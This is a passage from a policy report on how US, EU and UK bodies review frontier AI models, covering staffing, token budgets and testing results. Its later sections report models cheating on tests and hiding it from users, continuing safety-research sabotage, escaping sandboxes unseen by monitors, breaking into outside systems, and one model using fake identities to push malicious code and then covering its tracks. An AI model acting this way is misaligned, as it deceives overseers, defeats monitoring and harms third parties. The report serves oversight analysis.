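| GPT-5.6 preview to approval (June 26–July 7) | 11 | 7 | 77 |
| The longest window under the executive order | 30 | about 21 | about 231 |

The hypothetical office at the start of the report needed 40 person-days for a proper review, so each of these periods was long enough if the testers worked only on that case. They probably could not, because the two companies' cases overlapped in late June. However, the table excludes the testing officials did before each launch and any work by the NSA.

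The first row makes the decision on Fable 5 look better than it was. Officials can have had Amazon's report for about three days at most, and Anthropic had only hours between the first call and the order. That was enough time to reproduce the technique, but hardly enough to test it on a range of other models, agree on how serious it was and let Anthropic respond. Anthropic and the government then spent more than two weeks on that work while the models were offline.

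### Later releases and the secret framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. An official confirmed this on August 3 and announced an industry meeting for the next day, but would not describe the framework's contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, but it had to provide an index of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another record is a May 24 draft of the executive order, which the government identified as the record covering the framework's legal authority.

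The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They show that the government was reviewing customers as well as models, and was still doing so more than two months after GPT-5.6's public launch. The messages averaged about one every three days, but this rate is a poor measure of workload because a message may clear one partner or many, and the index does not name the models.

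Anthropic's next major release followed the June pattern. On September 1, it released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Later that month, the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, which is further evidence that officials were conducting such reviews.

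The five large American developers made at least 21 launches between the framework's completion and the end of November. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these involved covered models, how long officials spent reviewing each one or whether they asked for changes. The number of covered models could grow, because the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

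### Voluntary testing or licensing?

The administration's defenders see the order as a modest security measure. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes it as an "early look" at powerful models, without mandatory licensing. There is a good case for an early look, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is useful to both attackers and defenders, and a few weeks' head start lets banks, hospitals and utilities repair their systems first. If the administration had waited for Congress to write a law, several such models would have been on the market with no review arrangement.

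Critics accept much of this but object to the method. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, argues that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. The Center for American Progress points out that the government could secretly make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. The example is hypothetical, but a company or customer treated this way would have no published rule to cite and no appeal process.

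Past hostility between the administration and Anthropic makes the worry more credible. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. The treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that capability mattered too, since OpenAI had no such dispute with the government. Still, the government made a request of OpenAI and negotiated with it, whereas it issued Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties.

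The best evidence for the critics comes from Kessler, the head of export controls. When a member of Congress asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the order's procedure. A company that hears this will not treat the procedure as optional, so the government has something close to an approval system for models with the strongest cyber abilities. Nobody has shown that this system extends to the many less capable models that companies release each month.

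This kind of approval system lacks some of the protections of ordinary licensing. The threshold is secret, and American developers depend on officials' goodwill. China's filing process is far slower, but China publishes the pass marks in its technical standard, and a company that fails gets feedback and can try again.

Anthropic said on the day of the withdrawal that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The Federation of American Scientists proposes published criteria for trusted partners and assessments by federally funded research centers. These proposals would all slow officials down a little, but even a few days' delay before the June 12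 action might have been enough to determine whether the bypass gave attackers anything new.

### Did thin capacity lead to approval or restriction?

If the person close to Anthropic was right, officials tested Fable 5 and agreed to its release, then abruptly restricted it within a few days after another company found a fault. Understaffing could easily produce this sequence. Testers in an understaffed office have time to try only some of the possible attacks, so they miss faults in models they approve. Officials who don't trust the approval then overreact when a fault appears.

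But staffing is only part of the explanation. AISI, which has a much larger staff, also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Even a large team cannot try every prompt, so a narrow bypass found after release does not prove that the review was poor. The government also did not wait for CAISI's testers before deciding on the withdrawal, so having twice as many might have made no difference on June 12. It needed a rule about which faults justified a withdrawal, and a requirement to consult its own experts first.

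Officials were more cautious with GPT-5.6. They had no finished test or framework, so they limited who could use the model until they reached a decision. This is a reasonable way for a small office to manage risk, because a fault that reviewers miss will do less damage among 20 organizations than among millions of users. But it also means that everyone else has to wait for the model when the government is slow.

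The process has apparently become more routine since August. Officials may have become better at it, or they may now approve most models with little scrutiny. Knowing the number of person-days per review and the changes that officials requested would help to tell which, and the government could publish both without revealing any test questions.

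## European Union: supervision by the AI Office

The European Union has stronger formal powers over frontier models than Britain or the United States, but a developer does not need its approval to release one. The developer notifies the EU of the model, assesses its risks and submits a safety report. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can then ask questions, test the model, fine the developer and, in an extreme case, order the model off the market. About 70 people do this work. By early December 2026, four months after these powers took effect, they had sent many questions but had not opened a formal investigation.

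### What developers have to send

The rules come from the AI Act, an EU law that has applied in stages since 2024. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers including cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

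Under the Act, a model falls into the systemic-risk category by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can usually predict whether a model will pass this threshold, so the Commission may hear about it while it is still in training. A voluntary Code of Practice adds more detailed reporting duties for companies that sign it.

| What the developer sends | Deadline | Source of the duty |
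|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer knows that it will | AI Act, Article 52 |
| The company's general safety framework | Five business days after the company confirms it | Code of Practice |
| Safety report on the model | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report | Code of Practice |
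| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Five days after the developer learns of it | Code of Practice |

Officials therefore receive the safety report too late to study it before the launch. Fifteen business days is three weeks, so the full report on a model as short-lived as Gemini 4 Argon could arrive when the model was almost halfway to deprecation.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, while xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter and Meta has not signed it, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show another way that they meet them. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information.

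The Commission does not give the number of models notified or safety reports received in its announcements about enforcement, so outsiders can't calculate the AI Office's load ratio. They do, however, know far more about the office's staff than about China's reviewers.

### What the office can demand

Developers of the most capable models have had these duties since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them for the first year. It relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and developers discussed how to improve the companies' risk assessments. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office still prefers to start with these talks and may use its newer powers when the talks are not enough.

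*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating steps that the office has been able to take since August 2, 2026. First, it can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

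A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and close the case, much as it can in EU competition law. This appeals to a small office because it avoids years of litigation, but someone still has to check that the company keeps its commitments.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act applies the same ceiling to companies that ignore an information request or refuse access to a model, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1 percent for those failures. The higher ceiling matters because a company with something to hide might rather pay a small fine than comply.

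The Commission has begun to mention the strongest of these powers in public. On September 11, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could work well against a closed model, which the developer can switch off, but it would do much less about an open-weight model, because people who had already downloaded the weights would keep them.

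### Two units and about 70 people

The clearest staffing figures come from a Commission official who told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 people in six units. The official put 34 of them in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit. These two units supervise general-purpose models and together have 72 people, about half the total. The European Commission's *European AI Office* shows that the other four units deal with subjects such as robotics, health and the adoption of AI.

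Other counts differ only slightly. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units at 71 people. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives 36 for the safety unit alone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament (MEP) earlier in 2026 that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The gap between 36 and "over 40" could come from people joining and leaving or from different ways of counting temporary staff, and it is too small to change any conclusion about capacity.

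The Commission has proposed another 38 posts to help with enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis reports that about 40 contract positions should become available in the two units during 2027, and these are probably the same posts. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people, but perhaps not until more than a year after the enforcement powers began.

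On the assumptions used earlier for AISI and CAISI, a safety unit of 38 people could spend about 53 person-days on each launch by the five large American developers. This is slightly more than CAISI's 46 and well below AISI's 140. Any work on Mistral or the Chinese developers would leave less time for each of these launches.

The compliance unit's 34 people also can't spend all their time on frontier models. Since August, the office has enforced rules on chatbot labels and prohibited practices for AI products whose makers also built the underlying model, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. The EU gave it some of these duties in the same amendments that gave many companies more time by delaying other parts of the Act.

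Developers do not have to wait for the office before releasing a model, so a staff shortage does not produce a visible queue. Safety reports can go unchecked while the models they describe are on sale.

### Why hiring was slow

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that, as of 2025, recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay little tax. This is good pay in European academia, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer more, whereas AISI can pay above the usual civil service rates.

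The procedure also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in September 2025. The safety unit also had no head at that time.

Applicants must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the people who work at American AI companies and, since Brexit, most British researchers. There is also political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires it. There are few European specialists, and many have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

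Temporary contracts may also deter specialists. The posts planned for 2027 are contract positions, and a specialist might have to give up a secure job and move to Brussels to take one.

Still, the office has hired some well-qualified people. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. But at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, so the two bodies compete for the same small group of specialists.

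Pay and citizenship rules will also affect the 2027 posts. A larger budget would let the office advertise more jobs, but it would not make them more attractive or open them to American engineers.

### How many people would be enough?

On May 18, 2026, five MEPs from different political groups (Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss and Kristian Vigenin) wrote to the Commission to warn that the AI Office's resourcing "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Voss, a German conservative, had argued in December 2024 that the office's safety and compliance units needed at least 200 staff between them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 he complained that enforcement was still "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology.

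The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports this conclusion but not the method behind it, so it is unclear what workload those 160 people are meant to handle. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. The safety unit would need about 100 people to spend as long on each launch as AISI could, and adding the present compliance unit would bring the total to about 134. New duties could easily account for the other 26.

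If the 2027 posts bring the two units to 110, the Commission would need to add only about 17 people a year to reach 160 by 2030, which seems achievable even with slow hiring. But Pour Demain made its estimate before AI agents broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026, and meeting a 2030 target won't help with investigations that may start this winter.

The AI Office is also short of money. Transformer, citing figures from the Center for Future Generations, puts its funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million AISI started with. Only about half of the AI Office's staff supervise models, so the funding gap for this work is probably wider.

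### The scientific panel and the lead adviser

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed by the Commission in June 2026, provides some of the expertise the AI Office lacks. Its members can alert the office to systemic risks and advise it on classifying and evaluating models. According to the European Commission, most members are academics, and each serves a renewable two-year term. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher.

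The scientific panel can't order a company to do anything, but it has some formal influence over enforcement. If a majority of its members approves an alert about a model, the office can use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or demand changes, and the Commission may place the model in the systemic-risk category. A third of the members can authorize a request for information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel could also make it awkward for the Commission to ignore a danger.

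The panel also partly offsets the citizenship rule by giving the office access to experts it could not have hired as staff. Thirteen of the 60 members have non-EU nationalities, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and experts from the United States, Britain and China.

The panel's members have other jobs, so it can't replace full-time testers. It held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on November 23. Members were then still deciding the scope of their initial projects on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

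The office finally has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who is also on the Commission's list of panel members. He supports its work on testing and evaluating models. A senior scientist can help officials spot developers' claims that deserve a closer look and that a lawyer might miss.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. It fits an interview Virkkunen gave that week, which Euractiv published on August 26 in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

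The figure of more than 30 companies, often given in news reports about the requests, refers to questions about copyright. According to Euractiv, these companies received questions because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, and Virkkunen did not say how many. The office left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them for months.

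The safety questions covered several subjects:

- how developers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

These subjects suit a small office because each concerns something a company does routinely and should already have on file. But the answers describe procedures and do not show how a model behaves.

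In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients of binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Including Chinese companies is important because Chinese developers publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and the EU would otherwise supervise only the companies that cooperate.

The requests are easy to send, but they also create work for the office. If each of 30 replies took ten person-days to read and follow up, which is a guess, the total would be 300 person-days. The compliance unit has about 612 person-days a month (34 people working 18 days each), so copyright alone would occupy the entire unit for about half a month.

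### OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer incidents

Two incidents then gave the office its first serious case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a secure test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Later that month, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

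Benifei, Parliament's lead on AI, complained of the OpenAI incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both statements could be true, since a confidential report to the Commission would not reach Parliament or the public.

Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). This is the best evidence so far that officials read what companies send and do not accept it automatically.

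On October 9, the scientific panel held a special meeting about the incidents and then contributed questions. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

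On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The two companies made 11 launches between August 24 and the end of November, so the models now on sale are mostly newer than the ones that escaped.

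This pace is not unusual for the Commission. It opened proceedings against X within months of its rules for very large online platforms taking effect in 2023, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. An investigation can warn companies sooner than a fine can, but it is a slow way to fix a particular model.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

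The companies' best defence is that both incidents happened during testing. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development until a model goes on the market, and the lawyers Euronews consulted argued that this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission could cite Article 55, which requires developers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

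The Commission's argument is stronger for a model that is already on sale. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol publicly on July 9, so the exemption would be hard to apply to Sol if the test took place after that date. It would be easier to apply to an unreleased model. Virkkunen has called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), but a court may eventually have to decide.

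If the companies are right, the office's supervision starts too late, because a model that can break out of its test environment is dangerous before anyone buys it. The office would have no authority over how the developer contains the model before then.

### The difficulty of getting access to Mythos

Unlike AISI, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some unreleased frontier models, including Mythos. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's technology department but does not enforce the AI Act.

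At the time, the office could not require access. Virkkunen told Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. The Commission has also promised a blueprint for structured access to frontier models as part of a plan on cybersecurity and AI.

The new power may still fail in cases like this one. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and a developer that gives a model only to selected American organizations can argue that it has not put the model on sale in Europe. In September, the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. The White House could also ask American developers to keep new models from European officials, as it did with AISI that month. A developer might then have to choose between a European fine and a dispute with its own government.

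### Should a small office concentrate on a few developers?

Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, a figure that probably refers to one of the two units, and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She wants the AI Office to act before a major incident and suggests starting with cyber risk. She also warns against neglecting biological risks just because nobody has seen a warning sign yet.

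This approach makes sense because the most dangerous abilities appear first in a handful of models, and a company that already sends a detailed safety report gives officials something specific to question. The AI Office seems to have followed it in its safety requests. The main drawback is that the office may overlook a smaller developer, especially one that publishes its model's weights and never notifies the Commission.

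Critics also say the office relies on companies' own reports, however few companies it supervises. In November, Pour Demain and two other organizations argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. Christoph similarly warns against enforcement that produces paperwork without useful safety information.

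The office has a few ways to learn what companies leave out without using many resources. It has opened a whistleblower channel for people who work with developers, and another for businesses that build products on their models. It is also drawing up independence and qualification requirements for the external evaluators that developers use under the Code, according to the European Commission. But whistleblowers can report only what somebody inside the company has noticed, so they could not reveal a model's undiscovered ability to help with an attack.

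The AI Office would need far fewer people to read developers' reports than to repeat the tests behind them. If every launch by the five large American developers came with a document as long as the 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the office would receive about 1,370 pages a month. One official reading 100 pages a day could finish them in 14 days. Because testing takes so many more people, a small office tends to review documents instead unless its managers set time aside for testing.

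The AI Office could verify developers' reports more thoroughly by concentrating on fewer models. A third of its safety unit could supply about 2,700 person-days a year. If the office tested one model from each of the five developers every six months, it could devote about 270 person-days to each evaluation, nearly twice what AISI could give each launch. The other models would go untested, but developers would have a reason to report honestly on all of them if they did not know which one the office would choose.

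Even a well-staffed office would need political support to act on its findings. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would also take many staff away from testing models, since the same two units would have to supply most of the evidence.

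## How much government model tests find and miss

Staffing figures can be used to estimate how long AISI, CAISI and the AI Office could spend on a model, but not what they would find. Most of the direct evidence comes from AISI, which has published studies of its own methods and an account of a test that went badly wrong.

### How results depend on the computing budget

Testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In July 2026, AISI warned in *More compute, more capability* that tests with low token limits underrate what models can do, particularly at hacking. AISI ran frontier models at a range of limits and recorded how their scores changed on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare.

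| Test | Change in tokens per task | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks, best models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Longest task solved reliably rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Short cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Longest task solved reliably rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Scores rose about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Scores rose about 22% |
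| "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network | Up to at least 30 million | No model finished with less |

The hours are the time a skilled human would need, and "reliably" means the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. By this measure, an office using the smaller budget would have underestimated the best models' hacking ability by a factor of seven.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to be the most worrying ones. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. About 8 percent of the short cyber tasks needed at least 10 million tokens.

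Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, so tests with a small budget understate progress. AISI found that cyber ability among models released over the previous year grew about 60 percent faster when it measured at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

On a test of health questions, no model improved beyond its usual computing budget. Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see whether it succeeds. The warning about low-budget tests therefore applies strongly to the American executive order, whose threshold for covered models depends entirely on cyber ability. If the NSA tests with too small a budget, it could place a model below the threshold that belongs above it. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) notes that such underestimates could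 distort release decisions.

AISI itself doesn't always use large token budgets. In its April test of Claude Mythos Preview, it allowed 100 million tokens for each simulated network attack, and the model was still making progress when it reached the limit. When AISI compared open-weight and closed models in July, it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. One reason to economize, which AISI gave in an earlier study with the security company Irregular, is that setting the limit too high wastes money on tokens that achieve nothing.

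### What a small office could afford

The July comparison gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so it could have used at most 875 million tokens per model. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost $1,750. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt would increase the maximum cost to $35,000 per model, which even CAISI could afford for every major launch.

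Testing a model on fifty week-long tasks, with five attempts at each and a billion tokens per attempt, would cost $500,000. Under IFP's formula, an annual budget of $10 million includes about $680,000 for computing, enough for one such test a year. A developer could supply the computing free, but the office would then depend on the developer for the size of its tests as well as for access.

A short deadline is harder to overcome, because testers can run many attempts at once but can't split up a single long attempt, where each step depends on the one before. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol search for software flaws in campaigns that lasted several days. Officials with only three days, roughly the time between Fable 5's launch and the export controls, could not have finished a comparable test and then studied the results.

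A rushed test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to detect one that isn't there. Breaking into a simulated network is good evidence of a model's ability, however short the test was, but a model that fails may only have run out of tokens. An office with little time or money can therefore find reasons to restrict a model, but it will struggle to show that a model is safe to release.

AISI is trying to reduce the computing power that good tests need. It is working on "minimum informative budgets", based on the point at which extra computing power stops helping a model solve harder tasks, and on ways to predict the results of large test runs from smaller ones.

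### Which faults governments have found

Developers' system cards give some idea of what government testers contribute. Transformer found several vulnerabilities in them credited to AISI and none to CAISI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12 percent of samples in AISI's cyber tests. When the testers asked for impossibly good results on machine-learning tasks, the model often played down or omitted its cheating in its report to the user, while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. AISI also put the model into situations where sabotage of safety research had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage about 1 percent of the time, and in 76 percent of those cases it did not tell the user. It never started such sabotage on its own in AISI's tests.

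The table sets these findings beside what is known of CAISI's part.

| Model | Faults found by AISI | CAISI's part in published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | A universal jailbreak for cyber requests | Cyber tests, with their own section in the card |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June) | Several vulnerabilities | No vulnerabilities credited |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Cheating, misleading reports to users and jailbreaks | No vulnerabilities credited |
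| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Undetected escapes from a simulated sandbox | None listed in Mowshowitz's contents |

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a commentary that follows the order of Anthropic's card. Its contents list has entries for AISI and for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, but none for CAISI.

The clearest changes by developers concern universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request. AISI found one in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The security vendor Penligent reports that AISI found more universal jailbreaks in each round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, and that OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks AISI reported.

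These results are impressive because OpenAI was also looking hard for the same faults. It used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, equivalent to 80 chips running for a year, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Skilled testers probably still find attacks that a search of this size misses.

A model's tendency to cheat is harder to fix than a jailbreak. A developer can block a known jailbreak with a new filter, but OpenAI thinks the cheating may come partly from training that makes the model persistent. Fixing the cheating could therefore mean retraining the model, which a company is unlikely to do a week before launch.

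Other important findings came from outside government. After American and British officials had helped test Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to its withdrawal. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in METR's tests that METR did not consider its estimate of the model's software ability robust. The nonprofit SecureBio tested the same model's biological knowledge and concluded that it could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

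### Why CAISI's record looks empty

Counting published findings is unfair to CAISI, because the administration told it in June to pause its public reports. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 had separate sections on CAISI's and AISI's cyber tests. The cyber chapter of its July card for GPT-5.6 has a section only on AISI's. CAISI was still testing models in the meantime, so the pause may explain part of the difference.

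Even without a pause, the cards would be an incomplete record, because developers write them and decide how much of a tester's report to include, and both bodies keep some of their results private. The two bodies may also do different jobs. Attacking safeguards produces a list of faults, while measuring hacking ability produces a score, which would not count as a vulnerability.

The cards are better evidence of AISI's abilities than of CAISI's limits. They show that a government team with early access can find serious faults before launch and get some of them fixed, but they don't show how many faults the team missed.

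### Problems that extra staff would not solve

Some obstacles, such as limited access to a model's written reasoning, would remain even if an office doubled its staff. AISI found that monitors that read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning caught hidden misbehaviour well, while those that saw only its actions were much less reliable. Only the developer could supply the full reasoning, and AISI had it for this model but not for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so it could not compare the three properly.

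Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative to testers, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their working. According to a summary of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take about six minutes.

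In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64 percent of Mythos 5.2's runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

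Models also often suspect they are being tested. In one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96 percent of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports.

Cheating by models also makes scores harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. If testers count a cheated answer as a success, they overrate the model's skill at the intended task, but if they count it as a failure, they may overlook its ability to find loopholes. AISI detects cheating with an automated monitor and treats the monitor's counts as minimums because it may miss some cases.

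Simulated networks are easier targets than real ones. As of the GPT-5.5 test, AISI's simulations lacked features such as active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so a model's success in them may overstate the danger. The results also go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A newer version of Mythos later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. AISI is building harder simulations.

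### The test that reached real people

A government test can also do harm. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, running it 122 times in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took action against real people or organizations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

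AISI had deliberately given the model internet access to download tools, so the model did not break out of its sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the model's full ability. Both steps were common practice. But a mistake in some of the task instructions led the model to treat those tasks as impossible to complete within the rules. AISI also had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran. The activity began on July 25, and the security team noticed it on July 28, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. The team stopped all the runs within an hour.

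AISI had a warning in an earlier incident, which it described a week before the discovery. A model facing another accidentally unsolvable task ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

Testing such models safely therefore takes people who can restrict a network without making the test unrealistic, check that every task has a legitimate solution, and watch the model while it works. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and still got parts of this wrong. An office a third of its size, trying to finish before a launch date, would be less likely to catch a faulty instruction and might lack a security team able to shut everything down within an hour.

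Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic reported four incidents in cyber tests built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun adding live monitoring. AISI (2026) argues in its October follow-up that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is the right standard, but meeting it makes each test slower to prepare and will require spending part of any new budget on security engineers.

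### When two teams test the same model

The budget study varied computing power, but not the number of testers or the days they had. The closest evidence on the effect of using different testers comes from cases in which two teams examined the same model.

AISI agreed with CAISI that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, and also rated it level with GPT-5.3-Codex. This suggests that the smaller office can measure an openly available model about as well as the larger one. But the two bodies share research, so they may miss the same things.

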